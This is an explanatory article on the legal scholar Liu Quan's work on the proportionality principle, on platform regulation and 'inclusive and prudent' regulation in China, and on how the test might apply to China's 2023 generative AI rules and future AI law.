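# Liu Quan on China's AI law and proportionate regulation

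## Liu Quan and the proportionality test

Liu Quan (刘权) is a Chinese legal scholar at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing who writes on administrative law, the regulation of digital industries and legislation on artificial intelligence. The university's staff page *LIU Quan* (2016) lists Liu's fields as administrative law, administrative procedure, constitutional law and internet law, and records a doctorate in law and a stay as a visiting scholar at the University of Hamburg in 2012–13. Liu heads the law school's department of artificial intelligence and cyberlaw and is executive director of a research centre on the digital economy and the rule of law. The staff page and a 2021 article give Liu's rank as associate professor, while a 2017 article gives it as lecturer, so it may well have changed again. The scholar Liu Xianquan (刘宪权) is a different person.

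By 2014 Liu was publishing on the proportionality principle (比例原则), the legal test of whether a public measure's aim, effect and cost justify the burden it puts on people. Liu has proposed changes to the first and last steps of the test, which other Chinese scholars dispute.

### From the Berlin police to Chinese courts

The test began as a restraint on the police. Mei Yang (2020), in *比例原则的适用范围与限度* ("The scope and limits of the proportionality principle"), traces the idea to a German handbook of police law from 1802, whose author held that the police could use their powers only when necessary. Two court cases then developed it. In the Kreuzberg case of 1882, the Berlin police had capped the height of buildings in part of the city in the name of public welfare, and a Prussian court held that the cap went further than necessary. The statute let the police take measures "necessary" for public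 order. *人權法的相稱原則及酌情判斷餘地概念*, a short guide to proportionality in human rights law from the Hong Kong Department of Justice, explains that the court read that word to mean that a measure may be no stronger than its aim requires. In the second case, from 1958, the authorities in Bavaria had refused to let an applicant open a pharmacy because they thought the town needed only one. The Federal Constitutional Court found that they had plainly overestimated the danger of a second. After that judgment, scholars began to divide the principle into three steps.

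Zhang Lanlan pointed out in 2022, in *比例原则的私法适用何以可能* ("How can proportionality apply in private law?"), that the German constitutional court hardly separated the second step from the third in its early decades and shifted its emphasis to the third only in the 1970s. Professors supplied much of the test's orderly structure in the 1980s. Zhang also found the same reasoning in the original German Civil Code, which lets a person destroy someone else's property to escape an urgent danger if the destruction is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. This finding matters to a later dispute over where the test belongs.

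The principle spread fast in China. Mei searched the national database of judgments and found the phrase in 870 civil and 36 criminal judgments from 2010 to 2018, which is striking for a doctrine from administrative law (the law on what public authorities may do to people and firms). Wang Xu (2024) reports in *论比例原则在备案审查中的展开* that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress now lists proportionality among the points its reviewers should check when other bodies send it their rules.

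Wang Jing (2017), in *比例原则在行政实践中的适用* ("Applying proportionality in administrative practice"), discusses Chinese cities' limits on buying and driving cars, along with bans on internet cafés and campaigns against jaywalking. To illustrate the steps with a driving limit, suppose a city keeps each car off the road one weekday in five to reduce congestion.

Suitability requires that the measure help to achieve its aim, though on Mei's account partial help is enough. If most households respond by buying a second car and traffic stays the same, the ban fails this step. Necessity requires that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim as well. If retiming the traffic lights would clear the roads just as thoroughly, the city must do that instead. The Hong Kong guide illustrates this step with an English judge's image of using a steam hammer to crack a nut when a nutcracker would do. Balance requires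 that the benefit be in proportion to the harm. A ban that saves commuters a minute each but leaves night-shift nurses with no way to get to work could fail this step even if no less harmful measure would work. Yu Gaizhi (2023), in *比例原则刑法适用的限度*, an article on the test in criminal law, writes that the public gain has to be larger than the damage.

### Purpose as a first step

None of these steps tests whether the city should pursue its goal. If the real purpose of the driving ban were to bring customers to a taxi company owned by the mayor's family, the ban might suit that purpose very well, and there might be no gentler way to achieve it.

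Liu's best-documented change to the test closes this gap. In a 2014 article, 目的正当性与比例原则的重构 ("Legitimate purpose and the reconstruction of proportionality"), Liu argued for adding legitimate purpose before the three classic steps, so that the aim of a measure must be proper in itself. According to Mei, who disagrees, Liu and the scholar Jiang Hongzhen reason that the three-step version suited a state in which parliament set the aims and officials only carried them out. Chinese agencies now make a great deal of law themselves, so they choose aims as well as means, and a test of means alone leaves the choice of aim unexamined. Ye Huicheng (2025), in *比例原则的基本观念及其普遍化* ("The basic idea of proportionality and its universalisation"), reports Liu's other argument, that the main standard for judging public power cannot protect citizens' rights effectively if it ignores purpose.

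Mei argues that improper purposes should be dealt with outside the proportionality test. Whether an agency pursues a public interest is a yes-or-no question of legality, already covered by the rules that bind agencies to statute. Proportionality concerns how reasonably the agency pursues a lawful aim, which is a matter of degree. Mei also expects practical harm from mixing the two. A measure rejected for its purpose never reaches the other steps, so the review of means would decline. A judge who starts with purpose may also let moral distaste for a measure influence the whole inquiry. Mei takes an example from the legal scholars Dai Xin and Zhang Yongjian. Some Chinese authorities mark people who breach public morals as untrustworthy and have several agencies penalise them jointly, a practice one scholar condemned for its illegitimate purpose. But promoting public morals is an ordinary purpose,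 and on Dai and Zhang's reading the problem was the coercion.

The example shows well that purpose and means are easy to confuse. Mei also cites Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German constitutional court, who observed that the purpose stage there is so lenient that almost no law has ever failed it. This fits poorly with the rest of Mei's case. If Grimm is right, the extra step may be pointless, but it can hardly crowd out the later steps. German leniency also has little bearing on Liu's concern, which is with agencies that write their own aims.

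Opinion in China remains split on whether to add a separate step for judging purpose. Yu would add it, because under the three-step test a court could do nothing about an act with a bad purpose. Wang Xu argues for including it when the legislature reviews rules. Jiang Tao (2026) rebuilds the test for criminal law in *比例原则的刑法学再造* and examines purpose within the suitability step. In *比例原则目的正当性审查方法新论*, Zhai Yi and Jin Longjun attribute the whole dispute to the lack of a proper method for judging purposes. They propose weighing the rights a purpose would advance against the rights it would restrict, quantifying what can be quantified, and leaving the rest to free and equal discussion.

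### Balance as a ratio

Zhai and Jin's mixture of arithmetic and discussion resembles what Liu had already proposed for the other end of the test. Balance is the step that leaves a judge the most room. In the abstract of Liu (2017), *均衡性原则的具体化* ("Making the balance principle concrete"), the complaints are that judges abuse this discretion, measure interests too loosely and reason backwards from the result. Earlier repairs had either given the person doing the weighing a mathematical formula or had the parties argue the matter out as a question of fact. Liu wants both points of view at once. Cost-benefit analysis supplies a number for the least harmful measure:

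ratio = public benefit the measure promotes ÷ harm the measure causes

A rule of balance then determines whether a measure with that ratio is permissible. Liu describes this step as essentially an analysis of whether the purpose is necessary, that is, whether it is still worth pursuing given the burden that even the gentlest effective measure would impose.

The following example uses invented numbers, assuming that a single unit can measure both benefit and harm. The city has three ways to deal with its traffic.

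| Measure (invented figures) | Benefit | Harm | Benefit ÷ harm | Benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving ban | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Congestion charge | 60 | 20 | 3 | 40 |
| Posters asking people to take the bus | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The charge does less harm than the ban, but it also achieves less, 60 against the ban's 100. Under the Hong Kong Department of Justice's definition, a less restrictive measure rules out a harsher one only if it is equally effective, so the ban passes the necessity step. The charge and the posters pass too, since nothing gentler is as effective as either of them. If the step instead let any measure that helps at all rule out a harsher one, the posters would be chosen. Something like them would be chosen nearly every time, because there is almost always a weaker and milder option. Yu's version of balance does not decide between the three measures either,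 as all of them do more good than harm.

Liu's ratio applies to the least harmful measure, and which measure that is depends on how much the city has decided to achieve. If the city insists on a benefit of 100, only the ban delivers it, and the ratio to judge is 2. If the city will accept 60, the charge is the least harmful way to achieve it, and the ratio is 3. Either might be acceptable. But it is not safe to rank the measures by their ratios, since the posters have the best ratio of all and would leave the roads jammed. To choose between the ban and the charge, the city has to decide whether another 40 units of benefit justify another 30 of harm, and so how ambitious its aim should be. Liu addresses the right question by treating balance as a test of the purpose, but a ratio for a single measure does not make this comparison.

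Dai and Zhang would make it directly. In a 2018 article that Ye discusses at length, they call proportionality at most an incomplete form of cost-benefit analysis and would replace it with the Kaldor–Hicks standard, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. An official would list a measure's consequences, weigh them all on one scale and compare the total with those of the alternatives. On the invented figures, the official would choose the ban, which has the largest surplus. The proposal's main attraction is that it clearly answers a question the classic steps leave open. But the drivers bear a harm of 50, and nobody has to compensate them.

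Ye resists this first because of that sort of loss. Ye sees a right as a special kind of reason, based on what a person is due, so an official who trades it off against welfare at a standard rate has misunderstood it. There may also be no common scale for comparing the two. If defenders of cost-benefit analysis widen "welfare" to include rights, fairness and everything else, Ye doubts that they still have a distinct method. Mei similarly argues that cost-benefit analysis mostly measures facts, while judging balance also requires weighing values, partly by ranking some rights above others.

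Liu's position lies somewhere in between. Ye counts a 2021 article by Liu among the works that keep proportionality and cost-benefit analysis apart, but the article's title refers both to using cost-benefit analysis to make proportionality precise and to the limits of doing so. The 2017 proposal fits that description because it uses cost-benefit arithmetic for the last step and keeps the earlier steps as separate requirements, so a large surplus cannot justify a needlessly harsh measure. The worry about a common scale still applies. A ratio needs the same unit above and below the line, and an hour of one person's delay is not obviously convertible into another person's freedom to drive. Giving the parties a say in the weighing may make the number fairer, but it does not provide a common unit.

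### A limit or a balance

Ye also makes a more basic criticism that applies to both Liu and Mei. Ye argues that most Chinese scholars see proportionality as a limit on either public power or rights, and that both views treat one side as a tool for the other's benefit. Ye would rather see the principle as a way to balance rights against each other and against the public interest, without giving either side priority at the start.

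Ye borrows the doctrine of double effect from moral philosophy. It allows an act that does both good and harm if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good, the harm is a side effect and not the means to the good, and there is a weighty enough reason to accept the harm. For instance, a doctor may give a pregnant woman treatment that saves her life and ends the pregnancy, because the loss of the foetus is not what cures her. Likewise, a state may restrict a right as an unavoidable side effect of a public good, but may not use the restriction to obtain the good. Under this approach, Bavaria fails early in the pharmacy case, because keeping a pharmacist out of business was not an unavoidable side effect of protecting health. By contrast, in the 1926 American case *Euclid v. Ambler*, a village's zoning rules reduced the value of a company's 68 acres, and Ye accepts the loss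 as a side effect of orderly growth.

Ye concedes that both cases would have the same outcome under the old reading; the supposed gain is a justification that the losing side can accept. Even that gain looks doubtful. The driving ban relieves congestion by stopping people from driving, so the restriction is the means. Much the same seems true of zoning, which works by restricting what owners may build. Anyone who applied the doctrine strictly would have to strike down many ordinary prohibitions before weighing anything. The label "limit" fits Liu only loosely. The 2017 abstract gives balance two functions, to guard rights against excessive harm and to promote the welfare of society as a whole, and the second would be odd in a pure theory of limits.

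### Whom the test binds

The remaining dispute is over where the test applies, and Mei takes the narrowest view. The test developed to restrain a strong state facing a weak individual, and Mei would keep it in administrative law. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no restriction, so there is nothing to weigh. Private law deals with equals and has its own tools against bullying, including good faith and the ban on abusing one's rights. Criminal law already requires that the punishment fit the crime. In a war there is no time for the test's three steps, although Mei thought the test could still be applied to the measures taken against COVID-19 in early 2020. Mei (2022), in *比例原则可否升格为一项宪法原则*, also opposes making proportionality a constitutional principle, arguing that it is a tool for realising values such as the rule of law and does not rank alongside them.

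Within administrative law, Mei (2020) applies the proportionality test more broadly. *比例原则在给付行政中的适用* extends it to welfare and other benefits and changes the necessity requirement to suit them. Mei argues that when the state provides benefits, it should look for the greatest protection instead of the least harm.

A year later, Liu (2021) took the opposite view in *论个人信息处理的合法、正当、必要原则*, which examines the Chinese rule that anyone who handles personal information must do so lawfully, legitimately and only as necessary. Users click "agree" without much choice, so consent protects them less and less. Liu therefore emphasizes the other requirements. Legitimacy requires a specific, clear and reasonable purpose, which the handler may later change within what the person could reasonably expect. Necessity requires the handler to use the least harmful means that serve the purpose and to do what is needed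 to keep the data safe. Liu concludes that legitimacy and necessity together amount to proportionality in private law. As in the 2014 article, purpose comes first, but the party under scrutiny can now be a company.

Mei answers this in a 2020 article, arguing that a private party that abuses its advantage takes private freedom too far, and that the law should give the victim a remedy without importing a standard built for the state. Zhang Lanlan agrees with Liu more than Mei does. Zhang argues that if one side of a contract is so strong that the other has no real choice, the bargain can no longer be presumed fair and the state may step in. But the test then governs how far the state goes in correcting the bargain, and only indirectly what the strong party may do. Zhang also has a smaller objection to Liu's work on the abuse of rights, which uses a gross mismatch between gain and loss both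 to infer bad intent and to prove damage. Zhang thinks applying the test once would be enough.

Liu's argument about personal information is stronger than Mei's, at least where the law imposes the duty of necessity on companies. A judge must then decide what "necessary" means for a firm that holds the data of people who could not realistically refuse, and comparing purposes, means and harms gives the judge much more guidance than good faith alone.

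## Regulating platforms and new industries

Liu's work on the digital economy applies proportionality to the state when it regulates new kinds of business, and to large platforms when they regulate their own users. Liu (2022) discusses state regulation in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* ("The rule-of-law logic of inclusive and prudent regulation in the digital economy"). Inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管) is the Chinese policy of giving new industries time and room for error while intervening according to the size of the public risk. Liu supports the policy but worries that officials will apply it arbitrarily.

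### Where command and control fails

Under command-and-control regulation, the authorities write rules in advance, decide who may enter a market and punish anyone who breaks the rules. Liu thinks this can work when officials understand the business they regulate. In digital markets they often don't, and the rules come late. Lawmakers did not foresee self-driving cars when they wrote traffic law, and advertising law fell behind livestream selling. An official can stretch an old rule to cover a new business, and perhaps destroy it, or leave the business alone and take the blame if it collapses. Some agencies react by rushing out documents that are unlawful or unreasonable. Licensing also slows firms down, and weak firms may get permits through bribery.

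Sometimes a business breaks the rules without doing much harm. Chen Chao carried passengers in Jinan through a ride-hailing app without a taxi permit, and the city's transport office fined Chen 20,000 yuan and confiscated the takings. An appeal court agreed that Chen had broken the licensing rules but cancelled the penalty. In its view, the harm done by something new and useful depends on public opinion as well as on the regulations. Liu approves of the ruling because the fine was out of proportion to the small harm done. The result seems fair, but another driver could hardly have predicted it from the regulations.

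### Article 55 and the problem of timing

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the idea of "inclusive and prudent regulation" in a May 2016 work plan, though the name dates from January 2017. The plan required officials to monitor new internet businesses whose direction they could not yet judge, and to strictly control those with large potential risks. Liu finds the legal basis for this approach in Article 55 of the Regulation on Optimizing the Business Environment, in force since 1 January 2020. The article requires governments to apply the approach to new technologies, industries and business models, on the principle of encouraging innovation. They must write rules that suit the nature of each and leave enough room for development.

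Liu credits the policy with the growth of WeChat, the messaging and payment app. Officials worried about online speech and mobile payments but chose to watch before regulating. Ten government departments issued guidance on shared bicycles in 2017 after complaints about badly parked bikes and risks to users' money.

Other cases went worse. China's first peer-to-peer lending platform, which matched private lenders with borrowers, opened in 2007. The industry grew with few or no licences until a wave of collapses in 2018 left investors with heavy losses. Regulators also let face recognition spread for years. By the time the Supreme People's Court and the legislature acted in the summer of 2021, companies had already collected data on huge numbers of faces, which people cannot change the way they can change a password.

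In Liu's account, China regulated ride-hailing too loosely at first and then too strictly. Initially, almost anyone with a car and a driving licence could sign up, and the platforms fought ruinous price wars. From 2016 the platform, the driver and the car each needed a permit, and some cities added conditions on the driver's household registration or the car's engine. Many drivers carried on illegally. Liu also doubts the 2017 ban on initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens. Germany judges such offerings case by case, and the United States treats some of them as securities.

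Article 55 doesn't specify how much room regulators should leave for new industries. Officials must therefore judge whether, when and how to intervene, and two agencies may treat the same violation differently. Tailoring rules to each business makes the law fairer in one sense but harder to predict. Liu adds that officials who fear blame for being too lenient may prefer to regulate too much.

### Liu's five remedies

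The first remedy is to leave the market room by holding off on rules for a business whose direction is still unclear. Liu cites observation periods of one to two years, which Jilin province introduced in 2018 and the Laoshan district of Qingdao in 2020. Officials monitor the business during that time and step in before the period ends if they come to understand the risk or the business crosses a safety line. But officials can also wait too long, because once a technology is established and widely used, the public may resist regulation even of an obvious harm. Peer-to-peer lending ran for eleven years before it collapsed, and a fixed observation period would at least have forced officials to review it sooner.

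Liu also proposes opening up regulatory decisions. Disputes about new technology are often about values, in which officials have no special expertise. Besides hearings and expert meetings, Liu recommends regulatory impact analysis, a structured forecast of a rule's effects. The analysis would follow the enlarged proportionality test, starting with the rule's aim and ending with a cost-benefit comparison, and the agency should publish it so that firms and the public can challenge it. For coin offerings, regulators would have to ask whether a case-by-case scheme could protect investors as effectively as a ban would. The answer isn't obvious, since such a scheme needs staff who can work out what each token offers buyers. Liu admits that the procedure still involves subjective judgement and wants agencies to revisit their decisions as risks change.

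Experiments can supply some of the missing knowledge. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under relaxed rules and with less fear of punishment while the regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2015. The People's Bank of China began trials for financial technology in 2019, and five Chinese agencies started a sandbox for car safety in February 2022. Regulators may come to favour the firms they work with so closely, so Liu wants an independent third party to assess the results. Liu would also reward compliant firms with money, honours or lighter duties, since digital violations are expensive to detect.

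The fault-tolerance mechanism (容错机制) spares firms or officials some or all liability for errors made while trying something new. Liu even says that enforcement need not always be strict and that agencies need not pursue every violation. An agency might sign a settlement with a firm that promises to repair its compliance system, then reduce or drop the penalty after a probation period. In 2021, Shanxi province published a list of 81 minor violations for which its market regulators would waive the penalty. Jilin has four lists, covering no penalty, reduced penalties, lighter penalties and exemption from coercive measures. These lists probably improve predictability more than anything else Liu proposes, because firms can read them beforehand.

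Liu relies on Communist Party guidance from 2018 that separates officials' honest mistakes in reform from knowing misconduct. Article 7 of the Business Environment Regulation also allows officials to escape some or all liability for errors made while exploring new measures. Liu finds the article too abstract and asks for detailed procedures, fearing that agencies will abuse or ignore it.

All of this gives regulators more discretion, so Liu's last remedy is stronger supervision. Reviewers should check whether an agency had the power to make a rule and whether the rule creates licences without authority. A fair competition review should identify measures that keep firms out of a market or distort their costs. In cases against an agency, courts should also examine the document on which the agency based its decision, and ask whether the decision was reasonable as well as lawful.

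### Private companies with public functions

Liu had earlier called for similar restraints on companies. In *网络平台的公共性及其实现* ("The public character of online platforms and its realisation"), Liu (2020) argues that an online marketplace governs its users much as a state does. A large platform may have hundreds of rules or more. It can punish users with anything from a warning to the closure of their shop, and it settles disputes between buyers and sellers, who seldom go to court. It also controls the data that trade depends on.

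Liu calls this private power (私权力). The idea draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance to impose one's will against resistance. Liu does not call it public power, because users' agreement with the platform is commercial, not political, and not every platform is a monopoly. But a seller with years of reviews on one site cannot easily leave.

Contract law gives such sellers little help. In one case, a seller objected to a rule of the platform Pinduoduo that made sellers of fakes pay ten times the value of their sales. The court said the rule was not an ordinary contract term, because the platform organised the market and had to manage it. In another case, a court upheld a game company's decision to ban a player permanently without notice, because the contract did not promise notice. When a shop challenged the criteria the marketplace Tmall had used in declining to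 renew its contract, the court refused to judge whether they were reasonable. Liu makes a good point that some courts treat platforms as managers when the platforms punish someone, but as ordinary contracting parties when someone asks for a fair procedure.

Under Liu's alternative, a platform should give users notice before acting against them and, where necessary, give reasons and hear their reply. On substance, its measures should be proportionate, and it should treat users equally and compensate those who reasonably relied on a rule that it later changes. Equal treatment extends to algorithms. Platforms can use a customer's data to charge that person more than others for the same product, a practice known in Chinese as "killing the familiar" (杀熟) because it exploits regular customers. Liu accepts that moderate price differences may be reasonable but wants platforms to price fairly and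 remove algorithmic discrimination.

Platforms also owe duties to the public. Under the safe-harbour rule, a platform is not liable for a violation it neither knew about nor had reason to know about, provided it acts once it is notified. Liu thinks this encourages platforms to feign ignorance, and that as gatekeepers of their markets they should use better technology to find and prevent violations themselves.

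### Punishment by platform

Liu (2025) returns to the subject with stronger evidence in *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the penalty power of internet platforms"). In 2021 the national market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion. Both had punished merchants to stop them trading on rival platforms, for instance by pushing them down the search results. Hundreds of sellers on Temu, Pinduoduo's overseas marketplace, later protested against penalties they considered unreasonable and opaque.

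Liu wants a platform to choose the mildest penalty that works, so it should not close an account permanently if a temporary ban would be enough. One court came close to this reasoning when it called punishment a last resort and rejected a penalty because the company had not shown that the "likes" in dispute had seriously disturbed its platform. Liu also wants platforms to hold a hearing before imposing the most severe penalties, and thinks no contract should be able to waive notice.

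Liu would give users more protection when platforms penalise them automatically. Meituan, for example, has a system that searches reviews, transactions and behaviour for signs of abuse. Such systems can discriminate or make mistakes, so Liu would require the platform to explain an automated penalty and to have a person investigate when the user disputes the facts. Liu also cites official guidance from 2021 under which food-delivery platforms should aim for a middle value when setting couriers' targets, rather than use the "strictest algorithm".

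The theory is weakest in explaining where platforms get the power to punish. The state has not authorised them to do so, since users cannot sue them in administrative court, and no agency has delegated the task, since platforms do not have to act in an agency's name. Liu derives the power from rights that users give up when they click "agree", and from duties the law places on platforms. Yet Liu also says that this consent has become a formality, as the 2021 article on personal information had already suggested. The legal duties are a stronger basis, but they justify a penalty for selling fakes much more easily than one for breaking a purely commercial rule. The lack of meaningful consent does strengthen the case for letting courts examine the penalties.

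Liu also argues for limits on platforms' duties, because platforms are not public agencies and lack an agency's enforcement powers, and because heavy duties cost money and may discourage innovation. If the state passes its own work to platforms, it will have to give them more power, which makes the original problem worse. Liu therefore rejects a system in which the government manages platforms and leaves platforms to manage everyone else. Any regulation of platforms must also satisfy the principle of proportionality.

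Some scholars reject theories used to justify platform regulation. Li Jian (2023), in *数字平台管制* ("Regulating digital platforms"), criticises those that treat platforms as public utilities or common carriers. Li finds their concept of publicness too vague to show which firms to regulate, and would limit special duties to natural monopolies, which the state could break up and require to work with rival services. Liu Airu (2024), a different scholar from Liu Quan, argues in *网络平台行为规制中的基本权利私人间效力论之否定* against applying constitutional rights between private parties, because this unsettles ordinary law and does not protect the rights well.

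Li's criticism applies to Liu Quan's broad description of platforms as infrastructure. It applies less to a duty to explain a penalty, which makes sense for a large platform whether or not it is a natural monopoly. Liu Airu's criticism applies more directly, because Liu Quan's 2025 argument for proportionality relies partly on constitutional rights. The argument could be made without those rights, since the imbalance between platform and user is a reason for the same duties, and legislation could impose them.

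### The competition gap

Later critics of inclusive and prudent regulation say that practice has not matched the theory. Lu Chao (2024), in *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践* ("The administrative-law theory and Chinese practice of inclusive and prudent regulation"), finds that local governments seldom balance inclusiveness and prudence, and connects this with China's "developmental state", in which economic growth drives government. Wang Yongqiang (2024) credits the policy with helping platforms grow quickly, but argues in *包容审慎监管视角下平台经济竞争失序的法治应对* that the industry ministries in charge neglected competition law. Wang describes platforms that abuse their power over sellers, block links to rival services and buy up young competitors. *平台企业的双重面向及反垄断监管因应*, a 2024 article on antitrust and platforms, also attributes serious market disorder to lax antitrust supervision.

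Liu's remedies only partly answer Lu. Fault tolerance helps an official who regulates too much out of fear, but it does little about one who regulates too little because the local economy depends on the firm, and it may give that official an excuse. Observation periods and waiver lists also leave the decision to the local governments whose priorities Lu questions. Publishing an impact analysis would help more, because outsiders could see which risks the officials had accepted. Court review is most useful to a firm that an agency has punished, and Liu says little about how people harmed by an agency's inaction could use it.

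The answer to Wang is weaker because Liu's fair competition review covers what governments do. It might apply to a licence that protects local taxi firms, but it would not apply to Alibaba punishing a merchant. In 2020 Liu thought traditional antitrust law could hardly control platforms' power over their users. The 2021 fines suggest this view was too pessimistic, at least for cases brought by regulators rather than users.

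Liu's work on platforms fills some of the gap. The 2025 article requires a platform's penalties to have a legitimate purpose, which would rule out punishing a merchant for selling elsewhere. Huang Shaokun (2025) takes a similar approach in *数字私权力与平台自我优待的法律规制* ("Digital private power and the legal regulation of platform self-preferencing"). When a platform favours its own products, Huang would rely less on antitrust and use proportionality to judge, case by case, whether the platform has abused its private power. But these duties would not stop a platform from buying a young rival, because the purchase punishes nobody. For such purchases, Wang proposes a merger review that sorts deals by type and level.

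## Liu's proposals for AI legislation and AI duties

Liu's views on AI legislation are much harder to establish than those on platforms. Searches under Liu's name found no article or press comment on AI, but they did not separately cover Liu's work on algorithms, so an article on AI may well exist.

The Central University of Finance and Economics' accounts of Liu's career do not settle the matter. Its older English profile of Liu lists eleven papers from 2014 to 2018, none of them about AI. The university's application for a Beijing teaching prize, *2025年北京市高等教育教学成果奖推荐书* (2025), describes Liu as a professor and vice-dean of the law school. It credits Liu with seven sole-authored articles in two leading law journals and more than sixty in others, but does not name them. The only mention of AI in Liu's entry concerns its use in postgraduate teaching.

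It remains unclear whether Liu wants a comprehensive AI law, meaning a single national statute rather than separate rules for particular technologies or sectors. It is also unclear when Liu thinks China should pass one, who should enforce it, and who should pay when AI does harm. Liu's earlier work does not imply an answer. For example, someone who wants platforms to explain their automated penalties could favour either approach to legislation.

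### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China had no dedicated national AI law as of November 2026, according to the news outlet Caixin (2026) in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, but Liu's version of the proportionality test can still be tried on an existing AI rule. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2024), in *人工智能的法律探究*, calls them the country's first dedicated legislation on generative AI. The application below and its figures are not Liu's.

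Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), describes the April 2023 draft of the Measures as heavily weighted towards control, with duties running from development to the finished service. Seven government bodies issued the final text that July, leaving much more room for innovation. The draft had required a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any generative AI service offered to the public, but the final Measures require them only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public.

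In the assessment, the provider examines the risks of its service. Filing (备案) means registering the algorithm with the authorities, and is in principle less burdensome than obtaining a licence. Suppose a small company wants to launch a chatbot that answers questions about the news, and both duties apply to it.

### From purpose to necessity

"Security" is too vague a purpose to test. A rule for services with influence over public opinion could be used to stop a chatbot from sending thousands of people a false earthquake warning, which is a proper aim, or to shield officials from criticism, which would be much harder to defend. A reviewer would therefore need the agency to state which harms it wants to prevent. This discussion assumes that the aim is to prevent false emergency information.

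Both duties probably pass the suitability step. An assessment helps if the company finds and fixes faults it would otherwise have missed, and filing gives the authorities someone to contact when something goes wrong. But if the company replaces its model every few months, an assessment from January may be of little use for judging the chatbot people are using in June.

Necessity is more difficult because it requires a comparison with milder measures. Song Hualin (2025) offers a rough scale in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* ("Bringing tiered risk regulation under the rule of law"). Song justifies tiered regulation (分级分类) partly by proportionality, and would use licences and bans where risks are high, and filing and disclosure where they are low. Filing is therefore near the mild end. But if the authorities can delay a launch by refusing to accept a filing, the burden on the company is much the same as under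 a licence.

That possibility also raises a question of legal authority. In a Legal Daily interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng says that algorithm filing and security assessment currently rest on departmental rules, and recommends moving them into higher-level law in due course. In his 2022 article on inclusive and prudent regulation, Liu asked reviewers to check whether agencies' rules create licences without authority. A filing that works as a licence would need that check even if it were proportionate.

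The main alternative to assessing services before launch is to test them after launch and require quick corrections. The prior assessment fails the necessity step if these spot checks prevent as much harm with less burden, but passes if they miss faults that do their damage in the first hour. To determine whether spot checks are equally effective, the agency would need to know how many serious faults each method catches and how soon.

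Duplicate assessments are easier to judge. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that companies complain of repeated compliance work, too many prior procedures and a heavy load on small firms. These complaints concern AI regulation generally, so they do not show what these two duties cost. But if a company has already assessed the same model for the same risks under another rule, accepting that assessment would protect the public just as well and cost less. Requiring a second one would therefore fail the necessity step, whatever the size of the risk.

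### What balance needs to know

Suppose the prior assessment survives this far. Song describes risk as, in a sense, the total damage from a dangerous event multiplied by its probability. On that definition, the benefit of an assessment is the damage it can be expected to prevent, and Liu's ratio of benefit to harm becomes:

ratio = (probability without assessment − probability with assessment) × damage ÷ cost of assessment

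Suppose a serious incident would cause 500 million yuan of damage and the assessment costs 1 million yuan, including the cost of delaying the launch. These figures are invented, as are the probabilities in the table, which cover the period for which the assessment remains useful.

| Assumption | Probability without assessment | Probability with assessment | Expected benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
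| Incidents fairly common, assessment works well | 1% | 0.5% | 2.5 million yuan | 2.5 |
| Incidents rare, assessment works well | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.25 million yuan | 0.25 |
| Incidents fairly common, assessment works poorly | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5 million yuan | 0.5 |

If balance requires the benefit to exceed the harm, the assessment passes under the first assumption and fails under the other two. Its benefit equals its harm when it lowers the probability of an incident by 0.2 percentage points. To judge whether the duty is proportionate, an agency needs to know whether the real reduction is above or below that figure. That depends on how often chatbots fail and how well assessments prevent those failures, which more careful legal reasoning cannot establish.

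The test can sometimes give a result even without precise data. If the company's chatbot has so few users that the worst likely incident would do only 5 million yuan of damage, the assessment would have to lower the probability of an incident by 20 percentage points to break even. That is impossible if the initial probability is around 1%, so the duty would fail the test. This conclusion depends on the damage staying small, but users might copy a false warning onto a large social network. Song also cautions that tiered regulation can neglect low risks. It may be better to base the threshold on how far a service's output could spread than on the size of the company.

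When the plausible figures fall on both sides of the break-even point, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The duty fails the test if the agency must show that the benefit is larger, but passes if the company must show that it is smaller. The steps of the test do not specify who has this burden. Liu recommends a published impact analysis, which would at least require the agency to disclose its estimates.

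Demanding evidence first poses a further difficulty. Assessments are one way to obtain that evidence, so if regulators had to prove the size of a risk before requiring anyone to investigate it, they might never learn its size. The European Union faces the related problem of making risk evaluations meaningful while keeping them proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) examines EU duties, applicable since August 2025, that require providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate possible systemic risks.

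This is a good argument for a temporary duty, but a weaker one for assessing every service above the threshold, as the Measures do. If the agency wants to learn how often chatbots fail, assessing a random sample would probably be enough, at a much lower total cost. The agency could then use the results to decide whether a general duty is worth its cost. It would need a separate reason to assess every service in the meantime, such as evidence that even one missed fault could do very serious damage.

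## Rival designs for a Chinese AI law

China's government was already planning a national AI statute when it issued the Interim Measures in 2023. It has kept promising one since, and scholars have published several drafts that differ on permits, regulators and risk categories.

### The official timetable

In June 2023 the State Council's legislative plan included preparing a draft AI law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most national laws. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a forum by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), Zheng Zhifeng quoted the plan and expected a unified law to appear soon.

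A 2026 legal guide, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, finds no official draft of an AI law, although AI legislation is in the congress's work plans for 2025 and 2026. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan (全国人大常委会, 2026) lists 15 bills already under review and 19 due for a first reading, and AI is in neither group. Legislation on the "healthy development of AI" appears only as a preparatory item, alongside laws on telecommunications and pharmacists. The responsible bodies should research and draft it, and the Standing Committee will review it as circumstances allow.

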